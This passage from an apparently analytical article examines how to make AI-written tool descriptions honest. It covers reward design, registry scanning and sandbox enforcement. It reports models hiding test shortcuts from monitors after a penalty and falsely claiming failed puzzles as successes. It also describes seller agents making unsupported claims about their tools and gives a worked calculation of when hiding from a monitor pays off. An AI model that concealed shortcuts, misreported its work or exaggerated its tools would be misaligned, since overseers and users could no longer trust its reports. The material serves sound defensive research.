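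The paper also summarises related work suggesting that honesty in one setting can carry over to another. In Self-Report Fine-Tuning, a 2025 method, models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also admitted to hidden objectives. If documentation works the same way, training models to disclose a tool's file changes and uploads might also make them more likely to disclose that it charges fees or accesses passwords. Confirming this would require testing them on effects that the training left out.

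In Feng and colleagues' coding experiments, directly rewarding a model for admitting failure could increase or restore these admissions, but only if the model still made them occasionally. If it had stopped making them, there was nothing to reward, and a developer might have to start with written examples of good disclosures.

Feng and colleagues also tried to preserve existing honesty without rewarding it, by penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour on puzzles it failed. With the small model, this cut the standard deviation of the admission rate between runs from 0.189 to 0.089, but the model solved fewer puzzles. With a seven-billion-parameter model, it cut the standard deviation from 0.28 to 0.09 and the share of failures falsely claimed as successes from 27% to 14%. This method suits a model that already documents its code well, because it makes existing behaviour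 more consistent but doesn't teach new behaviour.

### Google's accidental penalty

Using a penalty instead of these rewards can teach a model to hide what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

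During the run, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common in the solutions, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the words stayed about as frequent, so the penalty probably made the model mention shortcuts less often.

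The 61% makes the change in openness look larger than it was. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 silently and 89 openly. A 26% rise would bring the total to 126 at the end, about 46 silent and 80 open. By this rough count, silent shortcuts quadrupled, while open ones fell by only a tenth. The model apparently wrote much less about its shortcuts even when it still mentioned them.

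Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, uses a mathematical model to work out when a penalty has this effect. An undetected shortcut earns 1 point. Suppose taking it costs 0.05 and hiding it costs another 0.05, and a monitor catches 90% of open shortcuts but only 40% of hidden ones. Without a penalty, an open shortcut is worth 0.95 and a hidden one 0.90, so the model has no reason to hide. If the developer withholds the reward whenever the monitor catches a shortcut, the values become

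open: 1 − 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.05

hidden: 1 − 0.40 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.50

If the model can't do the task honestly, giving up earns nothing, so hiding a shortcut is now its best option. To change that, the monitor would have to catch more than 90% of hidden shortcuts. On tasks that the model is confident it can do honestly, the penalty can work as intended.

Suppose a developer dislikes tools that upload files, and training subtracts a point whenever a description mentions an upload. The model can avoid the penalty by removing the upload from the code, but deleting the mention from the description is easier. A better penalty would use the effect log, subtracting one point for a recorded upload and another if the description doesn't mention it.

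| What the model does | Penalty for mentions | Penalty from the effect log |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a tool with no upload | 0 | 0 |
| Includes an upload and discloses it | −1 | −1 |
| Includes an upload and leaves it out | 0 | −2 |

With the second penalty, disclosure never makes the score worse. If the sandbox misses half of the uploads, the average penalty falls to 0.5 for a disclosed upload and 1 for an undisclosed one, so disclosing an upload still gives a better score.

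Google's result doesn't rule out training on descriptions. A grader can check a description against the code and the effect log, but it has no independent record of what a model was thinking, so it can't easily tell whether the model's written reasoning has become less complete. Side effects can also be legitimate, whereas shortcuts are usually misconduct. An email tool has to send email, and penalising every side effect would mostly discourage useful tools. The result does apply to any training in which mentioning an effect earns a lower reward than leaving it out.

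Registries could unintentionally create the same problem. If they reject tools whose documentation discloses uploads, and developers train models to get tools accepted, the models would learn to leave uploads out of the documentation.

Hochberg finds two alternatives that don't always favour concealment. One is to remove the reward for the shortcut, whether or not anyone detects it. The other is to reward the model for reporting that it can't do the task honestly, and to check some of the reports. In the example above, if the task is certainly impossible, a reward of more than 0.5 for reporting makes an honest report better for the model than a hidden shortcut. If the model thinks there is only an even chance that the task is impossible, and the developer checks half of the reports, the reward for reporting has to exceed about 0.67. Too large a reward would lead the model to give up on tasks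 it could have done.

According to Hochberg, OpenAI is expanding its graders to reward models for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. A model writing a tool might report, for example, that the specification asks for a fully local converter but the only available library uploads the file. OpenAI also leaves the rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a training sample, because changing them could teach models to conceal misalignment.

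Models sometimes disclose a problem in a code comment, where the calling agent can't see it. In *hacktrace* (2026), a study of coding models that cheat on their tests, 93% of the cheating solutions examined named the shortcut in a comment. A developer could compare the comments with the tool's description and move anything important into the description. Penalising the comments would be a mistake, since they may be the easiest evidence to find.

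### Honesty instructions and structured records

Changing the prompt takes much less work than training. In the scenario where a query never returned, adding "Be honest in your response." to the prompt greatly reduced the number of answers that left the problem out. The effect on GPT-5.5 was even larger in the original study by Huang and colleagues than in the replication. Rocchia reports that omissions in the original study fell from 59% to 2%.

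But the other 98% of GPT-5.5's answers mentioned the missing data and then used the old data anyway. A tool description could fail in the same way if it called a converter "local" in the first sentence and mentioned the upload in the last. An instruction for tool documentation should therefore ask for specific information, such as every lasting change to data and every transfer to another party, and require that no other claim contradict it. Rocchia cites a study by Guo and colleagues in which a specific instruction to report problems reduced deceptive reports when tools failed. Unlike training, both instructions work only if whoever runs the author model includes them.

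A form with a field for side effects may not be more dependable than an instruction. In Rocchia's replication from October 2026, the structured record had a section for unresolved items, but the missing data was mentioned in the record in only 30 of 100 cases, and in all 30 it was also mentioned in the prose.

The form helped somewhat. With a shorter form that had no section for unresolved items, the record mentioned the missing data in only six cases. However, the longer form also had many more fields and explanations, so the section for unresolved items may not have caused the difference. Prose omissions hardly changed, at 70 with the longer form, 78 with the shorter one and 73 with no form.

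Automatic checks of the form didn't help much either. Of the 70 false declarations that nothing was unresolved, 64 passed the rule checks in the form's original software, because a record can be complete and consistent but still false. The same could happen with MCP's annotation fields. An author model that leaves an upload out of the prose may well set openWorldHint to false in the same response, and a client might treat each as independent confirmation of the other.

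When a model declares that nothing is missing, Rocchia recommends checking the declaration against something observable or labelling it as the model's own claim. For a tool, software could fill in the side-effect field from the sandbox log. If the model has to fill it in, a separate session that sees the code but not the finished description might be less likely to repeat the description's omissions. Rocchia didn't test a record written after the answer or by another model.

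### An experiment on tool descriptions

Researchers have tried some of these methods on documentation without changing a model's weights. Eghbali and colleagues revised docstrings by regenerating them, and Anthropic had Claude rewrite tool descriptions to make the agents that used them more accurate. The training experiments described here used puzzles, simulated environments, coding problems and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and none involved training a model specifically to write tool descriptions.

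An experiment that did so could compare the rewards directly:

1. Collect several hundred tools with known side effects, and keep some kinds of effect, such as fees and access to passwords, out of the training set.
2. Train copies of the same coding model to describe the tools. Reward one group for the success of agents that use the descriptions, and others for a judge's rating, regeneration, coverage alone, coverage with precision, or a separate confession. Leave one group untrained and give it an honesty instruction.
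3. Have every model describe new tools, including ones with the effects that were missing from training. Measure coverage, precision and overclaimed functions, using people or a model that took no part in the training to read the descriptions.
4. Let the models write new tools as well as describe them. This would reveal whether a reward for documentation leads them to hide effects from the sandbox or add harmless ones.
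5. Tell the models in some tests that a registry rejects tools that send data out, and measure whether they disclose fewer uploads.

Two more groups would test whether Google's result carries over. Both would write the code and the description. One would lose reward for each upload it mentioned, and the other for each upload in the effect log. If the result does carry over, the first group's descriptions will mention far fewer uploads, but its code will still make most of the uploads it made before.

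The experiment would need many training runs. If disclosure varies between runs as much as admissions did with Feng and colleagues' small model, five runs per reward could reliably detect only differences of about 23 percentage points or more. With 20 runs per reward, the smallest reliably detectable difference would still be about 12 points. Researchers could afford that many runs with a small open model, then repeat the comparison between the two best rewards on a larger one.

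## How to publish and use tools whose descriptions may be wrong

A model trained to document its code honestly may still write for a publisher who gains whenever an agent picks the publisher's tool. Agents choose tools largely by their descriptions, so rewording a description can increase a tool's use, whether or not the new description is true.

### Why publishers drift toward overclaiming

In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two copies of the same tool and edited the description of one. They ran each request with the copies in both orders, because order affects which copy a model uses. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first copy in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. The table, from an early version of the paper titled *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, shows how many times more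 often each model correctly used the edited copy than the original.

| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that the tool is the most effective and "should be called whenever possible" | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| "This function is actively maintained." | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| "Trusted by OpenAI." | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| "Trusted by over 100,000 users worldwide." | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| A usage example | 1.1 | 1.6 |
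| Longer wording | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| All six | 12.2 | 11.2 |

Only the example and the longer wording could help an agent use the tool. The other edits are claims that a publisher could paste into any description.

Newer models respond to praise too. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, found that combining four kinds of praise raised how often GPT-5.4 nano chose a tool by 44 percentage points, and GPT-5.4 mini by 43. Adding a checkable specification helped only about as much as adding a single superlative. In a less controlled test of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the tool with a sales-heavy description 68% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3 chose it 95% of the time.

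When the tools differed, praise sometimes led nano to choose one that couldn't do the task. If the praised tool's numeric limit was too small, such as 5 MB for a 300 MB file, nano chose it 51% of the time, compared with 16% without praise. But praise never led either GPT model to a tool that lacked the necessary region or language.

Honest detail can also make models more likely to choose a tool. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) found in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* that explaining a tool's parameters led to a clear increase in its selection in 21 of 30 comparisons and a clear decrease in none. When a request included sending a copy to a second recipient, all five models chose the one email tool with a "cc" field. They would presumably have chosen it even if the field did nothing.

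A publisher who keeps whichever description attracts the most requests will tend to overclaim. Suppose an accurately described tool receives 500 requests and completes them all. Its publisher then claims a feature that the tool lacks, and requests rise to 650, of which 100 need the feature and fail. The tool now completes 550 requests, 50 more than before, although its success rate falls to about 85%. If the description instead failed to disclose that the tool uploads data, even the success rate wouldn't fall, because the requests would still be completed.

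In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) observed this drift with real tools. They ran ten Amazon data tools and ten Instagram ones on 360 questions per platform, so they knew which tools could answer which questions. They then gave each tool a seller agent, which saw the original description, a real output record, and all the competing descriptions with their selection counts. They told the agent to get its tool selected more often and did not mention honesty or exaggeration.

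With each of the five models tested, sellers eventually advertised data that their tools returned for fewer than half of the products or accounts. Gemini 3.8 Flash's final Amazon descriptions averaged 4.7 claims that the seller's own output record didn't support, compared with at most 0.8 for the other models. As the Gemini sellers copied one another, buyers could no longer tell the tools apart, and their success rate on Amazon fell from 89% to about 30%, close to what they would get by choosing at random. Buyers' success rate didn't fall with the other four seller models.

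The unsupported claims are better evidence of dishonesty than most published mismatches, because the sellers had relevant evidence available. Some of the claims may still be true, since a tool can return a field for one product and not another. The buyers also didn't see input formats, which real agents normally see.

An honest publisher can't easily opt out of this competition. In Wang's model of a registry with two equal tools, praise multiplies a tool's odds of selection by κ (kappa), so a praised tool facing an unpraised one gets a share of κ / (κ + 1). For nano, κ was about 23, which gives the praised tool 96% of the calls. If both publishers add praise, each returns to 50%, but one who then stops would fall to 4%.

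### Keeping the description and the code together

A developer should therefore avoid giving an agent selection counts as its goal. Success on held-out tasks is a better measure, provided that the agent can't improve it by dropping a disclosure. For every release, the publishing agent can follow the same routine:

1. Change the code and the description in the same commit. A script can block the release if the code has changed since the last check of the description.
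2. List the effects again from the new code and a sandbox log, in a session that doesn't see the old description.
3. Enter the effects in fixed fields, and correct any prose that contradicts them.
4. Record which version of the code the description covers.

For the PDF converter that uploads its files, the fields might look like this, with some details invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reads | The PDF that the caller names |
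| Writes | One Markdown file in the output folder |
| Deletes | Nothing |
| Sends | The whole PDF to an outside text-recognition service |
| Fees | None |
| Not tested | Files over 50 MB |
| Code version | 2.3.1 |

A reviewer can check an entry that reads "Nothing", whereas a description that doesn't mention deletion leaves it unclear whether the tool deletes anything. A model can still fill in a field falsely, so the entries should come from the log where possible. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes a similar record for MCP servers, with the publisher's cryptographic signature and a time limit on each permission. The signature shows who made the claims but doesn't verify that they are true.

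Fixed fields can also improve the calling agent's choices. In Wang's experiment, nano chose a tool with a sufficient limit 49% of the time when descriptions were praise-filled prose and 88% of the time when fields replaced the prose. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested adding each tool's level of access to its description. This reduced how often Qwen3.5-397B chose tools with more access than necessary by 19.3 percentage points, and how often GPT-5.2 did by 3.3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely chose such tools to begin with, and its rate did not change measurably.

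Corrections may not reach existing users. Gao and colleagues found that projects that copy a skill rarely adopt later updates to the original. A publisher who discovers an undisclosed upload should therefore announce it separately, and each copy should include the address of its source so that agents can check for corrections.

### What happened at ClawHub

ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw skills, shows how difficult central checking can be. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, counted 65,175 skills there in June 2026, almost twice as many as three months earlier. ClawHub showed results from three scanners: one based on a language model, one that analyses code without running it, and VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus engines. According to *SkillProbe* (2026), ClawHub scans skills after publication for malware, exposed passwords and malicious instructions.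 A skill with an inaccurate description can pass such a scan.

All three scanners gave a usable result for 61,990 skills, but they disagreed on 23,702 of them (38%). At least one scanner flagged 24,148 skills, and all three flagged only 446.

To find out which scanner was right, two people labelled 180 skills without seeing the scan results. They flagged any skill with a definite concern that deserved human review, even if it wasn't malicious. The table shows how each scanner scored against their labels.

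| Scanner | Precision | Recall | Acceptable skills wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 67.4% | 61.1% | 18.7% |
| Code analysis | 74.8% | 21.7% | 4.6% |
| VirusTotal | 50.7% | 25.1% | 15.5% |

Even among skills that no scanner flagged, about 24% had a concern. These estimates apply to a pool of 276 skills whose archived files Xiong and Zhang could match exactly, so the rates for the whole registry may differ.

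Users added little scrutiny. About 78% of the skills had neither a star nor a comment, and fewer than 2% had a comment. ClawHub later stopped displaying comments.

### What a registry should demand and label

The evidence a registry requires should depend on what a tool can do. For a tool that only reads public data, automatically comparing the description with the code may be enough. If a tool deletes files, sends data or spends money, the registry should also run it in a sandbox and compare the log with the declared effects. The registry should reject a tool for uploading data only if its description doesn't disclose the upload. Rejecting disclosed uploads too would give publishers a reason to hide them.

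Checks can focus on servers with known problems, because Shi and colleagues found that mismatches cluster within servers. One confirmed mismatch should therefore lead to a review of the whole server.

Xiong and Zhang advise registries to show what each scanner examined, which version it used and where it reached no result, instead of combining everything into one badge. A label such as "Effects matched a sandbox run of version 2.3.1" is more useful than "Verified". A registry that uses specific labels can also have one for descriptions nobody has checked.

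Labels can affect agents' choices. In Wang's less controlled experiment, four of five models chose the promoted tool less often when it was labelled "Sponsored", by 26–34 percentage points. A warning in the system prompt had a clear effect only on Claude. Nobody appears to have tested a label such as "description not checked", but a warning probably belongs in the registry rather than in each agent's prompt. Wang also recommends hiding sales text from agents and randomising the order of tools.

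Faghih and colleagues propose adding records of how tools behaved in earlier use, collected by a trusted third party or by agreement among agents. These records could reveal exaggerated claims that cause calls to fail, but would not reveal uploads that no caller noticed.

### An admission test that allows for resubmission

In November 2026, Chettupalli and Dingari proposed a statistical test for admitting skills to a registry. It measures whether a skill helps an agent, and it still works if the author keeps submitting new versions. A simplified form runs like this:

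1. The registry records a digital fingerprint of the skill before it creates the test tasks, so the author can't tailor the skill to them.
2. An agent attempts each task with and without the skill. An automatic check decides whether each attempt passes.
3. The test keeps a score, K, that starts at 1. If only the attempt with the skill passes, K is multiplied by 1.25. If only the attempt without it passes, K is multiplied by 0.75. Otherwise K stays the same.
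4. The registry admits the skill if K reaches 20.

A useless skill is no more likely to raise K than to lower it, so on average K doesn't grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that K ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%, however long the test runs. The registry can therefore stop the test as soon as K reaches 20. Fourteen wins in a row would be enough, since 1.25¹⁴ ≈ 22.7. The actual test adjusts the multipliers as results arrive.

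Resubmission breaks the guarantee if every attempt gets its own 5% allowance for error. In simulations, a useless skill submitted 20 times under this rule passed at least once 42.4% of the time. Chettupalli and Dingari instead divide one allowance among all versions of a skill, which cut that rate to 2.4%. For example, the first version might get 2.5% and the second 1.25%, raising the necessary scores to 40 and 80. Each halving of the allowance requires only about three more wins in a row, so an honest author needs little extra testing.

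Getting enough test tasks is harder. Chettupalli and Dingari estimate that a typical helpful skill needs 56 tasks to be admitted, or 135 if the registry also limits the share of useless skills among those it admits. The public benchmark they analysed provides only 18 comparisons per skill. In a live trial with Claude Haiku 5.5, the test admitted two helpful skills, one after 28 tasks and the other after 52. It rejected skills with wrong instructions and a skill that contained answers to public examples.

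A registry should check a skill's usefulness and the accuracy of its description separately, and shouldn't present a pass on one as evidence for the other. A converter that handles every PDF correctly but secretly uploads each one would pass this test of usefulness. An accurately described skill would fail if the agent did just as well without it. A placebo skill even passed because it happened to raise the pass rate.

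Description checks also need protection against publishers who resubmit a false description until it passes. By the earlier estimate, DCIChecker misses about 17% of mismatched tools. If each rewording of a false description had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one of five attempts would pass 61% of the time. A registry should keep earlier failures on record and require the publisher to correct the specific effect or claim that the checker flagged.

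### When a tool changes after approval

An approved tool can change later. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 8,900 servers with more than one version in the public MCP registry. In 40.6% of them, something changed silently, such as a description rewritten without any change to the server's identifiers. Many of these changes are presumably harmless, but 370 servers moved their remote address to a different host, and the protocol doesn't notify users who have already installed the server.

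The registry stores no tool definitions, so its records can't show whether a tool's own description has changed. A calling agent's operator should save the full list of tools at approval, compare it with the current list at each start, and require new approval if the tools' effects expand. For a local server, the operator can also pin the code so that only the approved version runs.

Pinning doesn't control what runs on someone else's server. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent the same test calls to tools on 16 servers. The behaviour of seven tools changed, even though every server's recorded version stayed the same. Such calls can reveal changed answers, but not what a remote server does with the data it receives.

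A registry also shouldn't limit repeat checks to tools that have changed before. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), an 89-day study, found that this approach leaves gaps. It recommends tying each approval to the exact content and periodically checking everything.

### The chance of a bad description among ten tools

With 11.2% of tools mismatched, the chance that ten independently chosen tools include at least one bad description is

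1 − (1 − 0.112)¹⁰ ≈ 0.70, or 70%.

If we count only undeclared side effects, which were recorded in 2.8% of tools, there is about a 25% chance that at least one of ten tools has a mismatch. If DCIChecker had passed all ten, leaving a 2.5% chance of a mismatch in each, the chance would still be about 22%.

Mismatches cluster by server, so tools from the same server aren't independent. If all ten tools came from one server, the chance of at least one bad description would be closer to 40%, since only 38% of servers with described tools have any mismatches. The average number of bad descriptions would still be about 1.1. Clustering makes a set with no bad descriptions more likely, but affected servers average about 2.5 mismatched tools.

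The advantage shrinks as an agent connects to more servers. Five average servers offer about 40 tools, and if mismatches occurred independently across tools, the chance of at least one would be 99%. If 35% of servers are affected, the chance is 1 − 0.65⁵, or 88%. An operator with several servers should therefore assume that at least one description is wrong and set each tool's permissions regardless of its description.

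### Enforcing the declared effects

An operator can enforce a tool's declaration by running the tool in a sandbox that blocks anything the declaration doesn't list. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule that a skill may run only if the operator permits every tool it declares. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) adds a sandbox that checks each action against the declared capabilities while the skill runs.

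Suppose the PDF converter's description lists reading one file and writing another, but not using the network. The sandbox gives the converter access to those two files but not to the network. When the code tries to upload the PDF, the connection fails and the document stays on the computer. The calling agent gets an error, and the operator can see in the log which undeclared effect caused it.

Enforcement also gives the publisher a reason to declare the upload, because the tool breaks if the declaration omits it. But the publisher could also keep the tool working by declaring every possible permission. The operator should therefore grant only the declared effects that the task needs, and the agent should count long permission lists against a tool when choosing between similar ones.

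The sandbox can't catch every problem:

- It doesn't detect missing features or safeguards. The order tool that promises a confirmation prompt and never shows one would still submit orders, because submitting orders is a declared effect.
- It can't prevent misuse of a permitted channel. A weather tool that may contact its own service could also send that service a user's search history.
- It can't control a remote server after the data arrives there.
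- It may stop a task halfway. If a tool deletes the original file before a blocked upload, the user may lose the file. The operator should test with copies and keep backups.

To reduce misuse, the operator can limit the addresses, folders and amounts of money that a tool may use, and require approval for actions that can't be undone. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that the software running a skill should refuse an irreversible call unless someone has explicitly approved it and the decision is on record. That would protect users even if the order tool had no confirmation prompt of its own.

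These protections aren't standard yet. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), MCP doesn't require isolation for local servers, and Claude Code's file and network isolation is optional. An operator has to turn on or build these protections before relying on them.

### What the checks cost

False alarms waste publishers' time and can keep accurate tools out of a registry. Among 1,000 skills like those in the ClawHub audit, about 390 would have a concern. The language-model scanner would flag about 350, but roughly 115 of those flags would be wrong, and it would miss about 150 of the skills with a concern. The scanner is therefore too unreliable to reject skills automatically. DCIChecker would do better at checking whether descriptions are accurate, with about 76 false alarms among 17,030 tools. A publisher should still be able to see the disputed line of code and ask a person to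 review it.

Fuller descriptions also use more of the agent's context. Fifty extra tokens for each of 40 tools would add 2,000 tokens, even in sessions that use none of the tools. *Toollery* (Tian and Guan, 2026) points out that longer tool lists raise costs, slow agents down and give them more irrelevant choices. The harness can reduce these problems by first selecting a few likely tools and then showing the agent their complete effect records. The agent should still see any deletions, payments or data transfers before it chooses a tool.

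Small publishers may struggle with requirements that a large company could easily meet. Each of Chettupalli and Dingari's live studies cost under $10 in total, but someone still has to create suitable tasks and an automatic way to check them. A registry can pay for standard checks and provide the sandbox. If it can't check a tool, it can list the tool as unchecked instead of refusing it. Operators can then run the tool without network access or permission to change existing files.
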